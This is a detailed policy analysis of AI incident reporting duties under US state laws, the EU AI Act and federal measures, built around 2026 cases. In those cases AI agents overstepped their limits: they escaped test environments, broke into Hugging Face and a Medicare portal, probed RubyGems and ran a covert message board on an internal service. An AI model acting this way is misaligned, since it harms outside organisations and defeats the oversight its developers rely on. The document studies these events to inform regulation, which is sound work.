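Arnold and Llerena say that after such a breach, a government would want to know how hard it was for the agents to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives they had, how different their safeguards were from those on public models, and how much work it took to stop them. It would also want to know whether OpenAI had seen anything similar earlier (it had, in May and June), whether any of the harm was still going on, and when testing would resume. The three laws do not require reports to include any of this. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the reports it receives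 but does not expressly empower it to demand more information.

New York may be able to go further. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a dedicated office, funded by fees on developers, that can issue regulations. New York and Illinois will also require each large developer to name three contacts to answer the state's questions.

### Is the narrow definition defensible?

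The main argument for a narrow definition is that it limits the burden on developers. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the safety documents developers must publish. A narrow definition should also keep trivial reports away from a small state office. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law to Mission Local, saying it was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Death and injury are also relatively easy to establish, so a company can tell whether it must report an incident.

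The report is only a few lines long, which weakens the argument about burden. Most of the work is deciding whether an event qualifies. A simpler rule, such as requiring developers to report any unauthorized access to someone else's computers, would produce more reports, but each would need less legal analysis. Legal certainty is a good argument for the three categories that depend on harm, but the Hugging Face breach shows that the deception category provides little certainty.

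The worry about trivial reports is more serious. Agents overstep their limits in small ways all the time, and a state office that received thousands of reports might miss the one that mattered. But the best-known AI incident of the year did not meet the definition, which could be broadened considerably without producing thousands of reports.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a law requiring reports only after mass casualties or enormous damage gives the government only information it would have anyway. This is largely right about the catastrophic-risk category, since a state would learn of 50 deaths without a report. The objection applies less well to the rest of the definition. A report could reveal that an AI model was behind a single death that had looked like an ordinary accident, and the deception category could bring to light something that only the developer had seen. Arnold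 and Llerena would keep deception as one possible trigger but rely on it less, and they would add model theft and loss of control even where nobody has been hurt. More generally, they suggest that a short, easy report can have a broad trigger, while narrow triggers suit duties that demand more work.

Before SB 53, California considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to him that its concerns were "hypothetical". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He has an interest in defending the vetoed bill, both as its author and as a candidate for Congress this year.

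### California's first year

Cal OES takes reports through the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. On the center's page, it invites developers to confidentially submit reports of critical safety incidents and their summaries of risk from internal use. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. Cal OES must review what developers send, but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

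The number of reports Cal OES has received appears to be unpublished. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If the count so far is zero, an outsider cannot tell whether nothing reportable has happened, companies have read the definition as narrowly as Cal OES does, or someone has broken the law.

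The first official information should come from an annual summary that Cal OES must send to the legislature and the governor starting January 1, 2027. The summary must contain anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may contain very little detail, because so few companies train frontier models that even an anonymous description could identify one. It also need not include incidents that fell below the threshold, as the Hugging Face breach did on Cal OES's reading.

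SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's and Illinois's annual summaries must include any recommended changes to each state's law as a whole, but the first summary is more than a year away.

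In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026). It describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Carnegie counts the way California sorts incoming information about incidents among the early choices that will shape its approach for years. It also concludes that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Measured against that purpose, the current definition has done badly. The 2026 breaches were some of the best evidence yet about how frontier models behave when their controls fail, and the reporting duty brought California none of it that is publicly known. (One of the guide's writers, Michael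 Chen, has since joined Cal OES, which may help with the sorting.)

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 in response to the Hugging Face breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting state report, released on November 18, recommends that California expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards itself, and gain the authority to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are recommendations, and as of early December the 2025 definition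 still applies.

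## What must developers report in the European Union and other countries?

California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, according to Cal OES, but OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. EU rules require far more detail than the US state laws and carry much larger fines. But lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules cover a break-in that physically hurts nobody, and whether they cover a model still in testing. Nearly all the known incidents of 2026 raise at least one of those questions.

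### Models and high-risk systems

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, which the Act classifies as carrying "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal.

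This duty began in August 2025. Models on the market before then have a transitional period, so the law firm WSGR advises developers to confirm which of their models the rules currently cover.

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, which are finished products or tools rather than the models inside them. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. Its provider must report incidents to the market surveillance authority (roughly, the product safety regulator) of the country where they happened.

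Article 73 appears to be formally in force but to have nothing to apply to until December 2027. Its start date was August 2, 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, does not include it in the list of provisions with new dates. But the amendments postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

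Even then it will miss many systems. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for as long as its maker leaves the design alone. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

The amendments also make the AI Office, rather than national regulators, solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. When supervising those systems, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep its data, whereas California's law gives Cal OES no comparable powers.

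### The definition of a serious incident

Both duties depend on the Act's definition of a "serious incident". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, another law firm summary, sets it out as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

1. A person's death, or "serious harm to a person's health".
2. A "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.
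3. An infringement of EU legal obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights".
4. "Serious harm to property or the environment".

The European Union's definition, which requires only one of the listed outcomes, is broader in most respects than the American state definitions. A single death counts however the model contributed to it, whereas California also requires stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk. Property damage can count even when it is well below $1 billion. The European definition also covers violations of rights, such as unlawful discrimination, which the state definitions omit.

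The EU definition is narrower in one respect, because it has no equivalent of California's deception category. Developers would probably not have to report a model that disabled their monitoring and then did nothing else, or a near miss. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance on Article 73 that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and requires no reports of the latter.

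### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The table compares these deadlines with those in Article 73.

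| Outcome | First report under the Code | Deadline under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days (2 for a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several countries) |

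After the first report, a signatory updates the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. It keeps its records for at least five years. It may group similar incidents into one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident.

The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, what the developer is doing in response, and what it recommends the authorities do. If the developer does not know something yet, it can say so. The final report adds an analysis of root causes, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It also covers related patterns the developer has noticed in its monitoring, which can include data on near misses.

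Wei and Heim recommend this kind of phased reporting, which would have given a government most of what Arnold and Llerena thought California should want to know. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25. The root-cause analysis would presumably have had to address the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June.

The Code also does a little to address slow detection. Evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company realizes an incident has happened, so signatories agree to track relevant information continuously. This commits them to keeping good records, but it doesn't set a standard for how quickly they must find an incident in those records.

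### What binds whom

The duty to report in Article 55 legally binds every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not the developer signed the Code. The deadlines above are commitments by the Code's signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta must therefore still report "without undue delay" but has not agreed to specific deadlines.

Signing helps developers because they can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following a code that the Commission has judged adequate. The July amendments limit this benefit. According to their preamble, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, so a regulator need not assume that a company has obeyed the Act because it followed the Code. By the same logic, a signatory that reports on day six has not automatically broken the law, although it would struggle to justify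 the delay.

Documents that rank below the Code are not binding. The Commission published a reporting template on November 4, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the template as one way to show compliance with Article 55. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission explains how it interprets "serious incident," but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the term means.

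The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. New York or Illinois could seek at most $3 million per violation from the same company.

### Does a break-in count if nobody is hurt?

Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and no power station shut down. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post for a training company, argues that OpenAI may not have had to file the report. Even Euractiv, which reported that OpenAI had failed to file a report on another case, acknowledged that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

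The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a category with its own deadline, which suggests that developers must report them even when they cause none of the four harms listed in the Act. But a voluntary code cannot add a fifth outcome to the Act's definition. A developer could therefore argue that the category only sets the deadline for breaches that also cause one of the four harms. Under that reading, the theft of a hospital's data would be reportable only if patients were harmed as a result, and the developer would have five days to report it. A decent argument against this reading is that OpenAI and others would have agreed to a separate category that adds very little.

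A break-in could more plausibly meet the definition itself in two ways. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so a break-in that exposes personal data may lead to an infringement of obligations that protect that right. Damage to a company's servers or data might also be serious harm to property, though the Act does not say how much damage is serious or whether data counts as property. OpenAI's agents took credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face, so either argument is at least arguable.

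Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The wording of the definition makes that combination quite plausible. A reporting duty that depends on what an agent finds when it breaks into a system is a poor way to learn about such agents. If an agent broke into two companies in the same way and found a customer database at the first but only source code that was about to become public at the second, the data protection route would cover only the first break-in, although both would reveal the same thing about the agent and its developer's controls.

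RubyGems is at the lower end of the range. If OpenAI is right that the use was harmless, there was no listed harm to report. If the outside researchers are right that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw, a failed attempt would be a near miss, which the Act also leaves out. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since it reported the Hugging Face breach, apparently its most serious known case, but not RubyGems.

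### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The second dispute, over whether the AI Act applies to the Hugging Face breach at all, could make the first irrelevant. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service. The breach happened during an evaluation and mostly involved an unreleased research model.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped from a test, and thought the law's drafters did not foresee such escapes. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The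 Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions and adds that Hugging Face operates globally and that the breach affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's is the plainer reading of the text. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", by which the Act means trials that gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose outside a laboratory. One could say that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but an escape isn't a trial of that kind.

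The Commission has other, better arguments. The exemption covers work done before a model reaches the market, so it would not obviously protect any tested model that OpenAI had already released in the EU. The Act's preamble also says, in a passage about companies' internal use of their own models, that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A preamble can guide a court but cannot override an article, and this passage may apply only to models already on the market. The Commission might also avoid the problem by looking at the company's conduct as a whole. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

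Even if the Commission's interpretation prevailed, it would leave a large gap in reporting. According to the anonymous official, the Act becomes enforceable only after a model has escaped and affected the EU market. In June, OpenAI's staff found agents using an internal service as a message board. The escape to Hugging Face had not happened yet, so the AI Office would have had no right to be told. The Medicare portal breach affected an outside organization, but in Australia rather than the EU. If Scannell is right, developers could treat nearly everything that went wrong in this year's tests as outside the reporting duty.

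### The first enforcement

Developers' duty to report serious incidents began a year before anyone could fine them for failing to do so. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. They let it demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn from the market. The Hugging Face breach took place three weeks before these powers began, and OpenAI could also cite that timing if the Commission ever tries to punish it for the episode.

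Before it had these powers, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the office planned to continue these dialogues after August and use its formal powers where they were not enough. The first formal step came within weeks. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in late August that the Commission had sent requests for information to some developers of the "most advanced" models, but she did not name them.

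The Commission's requests covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company has to answer. If it ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and can then fine the company for failing to respond.

Virkkunen described the requests again in two October speeches, still without naming companies. In one, on October 9, she told the Act's panel of scientific advisers that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

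The companies' names and the word "investigation" came from the press. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on October 14, reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. It said both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. A request for information is a much earlier step than formal proceedings, and the Commission had announced no proceedings against either company. It later confirmed that it was questioning them.

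In November, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

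More than three months after the Hugging Face breach became public, the Commission still had to ask two of the world's largest AI developers how many incidents they had experienced. Its scientific advisers had warned in October that many incidents may go unreported.

Bloomberg then reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A formal case would probably produce the first official answer on the testing exemption, and a court could eventually review that answer.

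In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other organizations asked EU leaders to follow up the Commission's requests with evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Checking is especially important for incident reports. The AI Office knows to ask about RubyGems, for example, because outside researchers found it.

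### Australia, China and the United Kingdom

The EU rules would have done little for Services Australia, which waited 29 days for a warning after OpenAI documented the Medicare breach. A proposal in Australia would require developers to report "rogue" AI incidents, but its usefulness will depend largely on how the law defines "rogue". If the definition covers only successful intrusions, OpenAI could again say nothing about a failed attempt like the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The law would also need to name who receives the reports, so that the next warning does not go to an inbox for public tips.

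China has some of the world's fastest reporting deadlines, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents above a set level of severity within one hour. Most other network operators have four hours. The criteria for severity include leaks of personal data about more than a million people and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). Operators must also submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

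These measures apply to an AI company in China because it runs a network. It would have to report if attackers stole its users' data or a fault caused a large enough chatbot outage. But the duty falls on the operator whose network suffers the incident. If the company's agent broke into somebody else's servers, the victim would have to report the break-in, quite possibly without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. Hugging Face was in that position for several days in July. China's separate requirement that AI providers report illegal content would not cover the break-in either.

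The United Kingdom has put more effort into testing models than into making developers report. Wei and Heim counted no mandatory reporting rules for general-purpose AI there as of July 2025. That November, the government introduced a cybersecurity bill that proposed a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, but only for attacks on essential services, data centers and IT providers. The AI Security Institute's testing uncovered one of this year's incidents, but testing can only catch incidents that involve the models being tested, during the tests. It could not have found the Medicare breach, which began with an ordinary research task inside OpenAI.

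### A common form from the OECD

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to make reports from different places comparable. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, from the date and type of harm to details of the model and its task. Seven are mandatory for anyone using the framework, but the framework creates no legal duty to report. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission seeks to align EU reporting with the framework, so a company might eventually reuse much of one report for several governments.

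The OECD's definition of an AI incident closely resembles the EU's and lists similar harms, but it expressly includes harm from developing an AI system as well as from its use or malfunction. If an agent caused one of those harms during a test, the event would therefore count as an incident whether or not anyone had put the agent into service. The EU could do the same for Article 55, but it would have to amend the testing exemption as well as the definition.

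## Which US federal agencies receive reports, and who is responsible for which risk?

No US federal agency is legally entitled to a report of an incident just because it involves AI. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law aimed at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and no general duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Since September, the White House has demanded reports, chosen an official to design a way of collecting them, and published guidance, but developers still have to work out where to send their reports.

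### What federal law already compels

The closest thing to a general federal reporting duty is a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requirement meant to benefit investors. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that investors would care about it. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances.

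This rule fits AI incidents badly. It concerns incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so if a developer's agent breaks into somebody else's server, the developer may have nothing to disclose. A very large company could also decide that a break-in at a small one was immaterial to its shareholders. And the rule does not apply to private companies. (Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, so it would come under the rule once listed.)

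All 50 states have data breach laws that require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Federal statutes add duties for industries such as health care and finance, but there is no comprehensive federal breach law. If an AI agent copied a hospital's patient records, someone would have to report the exposure, but these laws are not designed to establish why the agent copied them.

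Other agencies can act after the fact. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue a company for concealing known dangers in its systems, and the Justice Department could try to apply fraud and computer crime statutes to a developer that recklessly let its system commit a crime. Agencies can use these powers to punish only if they learn of the event some other way.

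This leaves out a lot, including the unfinished visa applications. Anthropic told the State Department about them, although they exposed no personal data and it is hard to see why an investor would have cared.

### The measures of autumn 2026

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to the White House Accord. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

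Around the same time, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.

The friendly tone lasted less than two weeks. On October 9, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms, the Force announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents. According to Aydogan, it described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

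On October 15 the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The period therefore ends on February 12, 2027. The Force also assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, to design the reporting process. Stan says the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other issues. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

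The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary key practices for handling incidents in training and testing. NIST took part through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models. The last three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Hoefer notes that the document creates channels for sending information about control incidents and near misses to all three agencies.

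Within a week, the government had started one reporting process in the Pentagon and opened another through three agencies. Hoefer sees the two as having different scopes, because the Force handles incidents of every kind and the guidance covers agents that overstep their limits. But they overlap on the kind of event that caused the alarm this year. The Hugging Face breach was both a hack, which is Michael's responsibility, and a control incident, which is the three agencies' responsibility.

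The agencies' descriptions of control incidents differ slightly. The joint guidance includes actions that affect nobody outside the developer, but the NSA's press release on the guidance describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026). Someone who read only the press release might reasonably have concluded that the message board OpenAI's agents ran in June did not count.

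### Does the October 9 statement bind anyone?

The Super Intelligence Force probably cannot by itself compel private companies to hand over information. The government normally needs a statute, or a rule based on one, to do so, and the Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Aydogan adds that the October 9 statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 requirement to report test results, which Trump revoked, rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand certain information from industry.

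Companies may comply anyway, because the officials behind the statement can hurt them in other ways. Michael has promised to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

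Andrew Ferguson, another of the Force's leaders, chairs the FTC. If a developer publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one, the FTC might be able to treat the broken promise as a deceptive practice. That would make a voluntary commitment more like a duty, but only for companies that had made one.

This pressure is too vague, however, for a developer to tell which events to report, how soon "immediately" is, or what would happen if it reported late. If the government punished a late report with export controls, the company could argue in court that Congress created those controls for another purpose. Vague pressure probably works better on a spectacular event that will become public anyway than on a failed intrusion that only the developer knows about, like the one OpenAI decided not to disclose in Australia.

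### Where the process stands

In November the administration changed its approach to companies, which the Force had been threatening a month earlier. On November 12, the Force discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A Chinese news report, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), cites an unnamed official who said the Force also wanted AI developers to benefit. The Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, arguing that the old standards for taking action against companies discouraged them from sharing important information.

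Michael was still discussing reporting protocols with the labs at that meeting, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. On November 30, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

In a December 7 memo on cybersecurity reporting, the White House told agencies to review their policies immediately and to encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months, and the memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose (Stan 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report.

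The memo is about cybersecurity, but the false police tip and the visa forms were not cyberattacks. A developer reporting something similar could not be sure that any protection an agency adopted under the memo would apply. Each agency is also supposed to review its own rules, so a developer might be protected when reporting to one agency but not to another.

A federal law protects companies that share cyber threat data with the government, but it has been in effect under a temporary extension. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to renew it before the extension expired in December, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

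### The bills would send reports to Commerce

Congress could decide which agency receives reports, and the main bills would all give that role to the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed bill on reporting. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks. Those developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. Commerce would have to require faster reports if there were an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, but the bill does not set a deadline for these reports.

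The list of reportable events is much broader than California's. It includes:

- a model's attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get into systems without authorization;
- theft of model weights, and attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if that could have serious implications for security;
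- serious near misses that came to nothing only through luck or somebody else's actions.

This would send both incident reports and much catastrophic-risk information to one department. The Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report involving an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days about other reports. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million. Each further day would count as a separate offense, so the total could far exceed the state fines.

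The bill specifies less about what happens inside the government. Commerce may share reports with other agencies, including law enforcement and the intelligence agencies, but does not have to. A report about help with a pathogen could therefore never reach anyone who works on pathogens, unless an official at Commerce recognized its importance. The choice of committees to notify is also odd. The list includes the intelligence and energy committees but not the armed services committees, which oversee Michael's department, or the homeland security committees, which oversee CISA.

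Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that would each create a new AI regulator inside Commerce. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has been revised at least once. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, July's version required developers to report incidents from the day a training run crossed a set amount of computing, regardless of their revenue. That avoids a weakness in the state laws, which cannot fine developers with revenue below $500 million for failing to report. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

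Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the regulator would not depend entirely on what companies choose to report. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The White House is building a reporting process in the Pentagon, while the bills would build one in Commerce. If Congress acts after Michael finishes the Pentagon process, developers may have to switch systems or report to both.

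### Which agency has which risk

Several documents divide AI risks among federal agencies, but hardly any specify who should receive a report. The most systematic was President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024, which dealt with testing. It made the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, responsible for voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The NSA was responsible for classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for nuclear and radiological ones. The memorandum told the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute to make a joint plan for classified biological and chemical tests.

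It is unclear how many of these assignments still stand. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order but not the memorandum, though he also ordered a review of policies that had followed from the order, including the memorandum. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute and confirmed it as the industry's main contact for testing, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so that part of the arrangement has survived in some form. The nuclear assignment has less recent support. When the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, it named three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use applications"; and control of models. Nuclear risk presumably falls under the second.

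| Risk | Bodies with a role | What gives them the role | Who receives a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | CAISSI, NSA, CISA; Michael's planned process | October key practices; the Force's October 15 assignment; 2024 memorandum for NSA's tests | Several bodies |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISSI, Energy, Homeland Security | Commerce's 2025 announcement; 2024 memorandum | Nobody in particular; several bodies share the testing |
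| Nuclear weapons | NNSA | 2024 memorandum | Nobody in particular; NNSA led the testing |
| Theft of model weights | Michael's planned process; the FBI, which investigates such crimes | The Force's October 15 assignment; the FBI's general powers | Unsettled |
| Loss of control | CAISSI, NSA, CISA; Michael's planned process | October key practices; the Force's October 9 statement and October 15 assignment | Several bodies |

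More federal bodies claim responsibility for cyberattacks than for any other risk. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the government announced another group in July, not listed in the table, that brings AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on software vulnerabilities. CISA's role is uncertain. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported on October 5 that the agency was missing from the government's newest AI security project, but eleven days later CISA published the key practices with two co-authors.

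The reporting route for stolen model weights depends on how they were copied. If foreign hackers copy a model, that is an ordinary cyber incident, which the October guidance on control incidents does not cover. If an AI agent copies the model to an outside server without being told to, that is a control incident, and the guidance directs the report to CAISSI, the NSA and CISA. A company may not know in the first few hours which of these has happened, and the danger to others could be much the same in both cases.

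For loss of control, receiving a report is also different from running an emergency. Three agencies can read the same report, but they can't each decide separately whether to ask a cloud provider to shut down a data center. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, with potentially catastrophic results, and recommends comprehensive emergency protocols.

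### One test result, seven offices

Suppose a large developer in California tests an unreleased model in January 2027. The model finds unknown flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants. It also gives a novice unusually good help with growing a dangerous virus. The model does what the testers ask and stays inside the test environment, and nobody is hurt.

The SEC does not require a report because there was no cybersecurity incident, and the breach laws don't apply either. Under the October guidance, this is not a control incident because the testers instructed the model to do these things. The Force's October 9 statement was about incidents, and a test result is arguably not one. Michael's process may eventually cover it among the "other issues."

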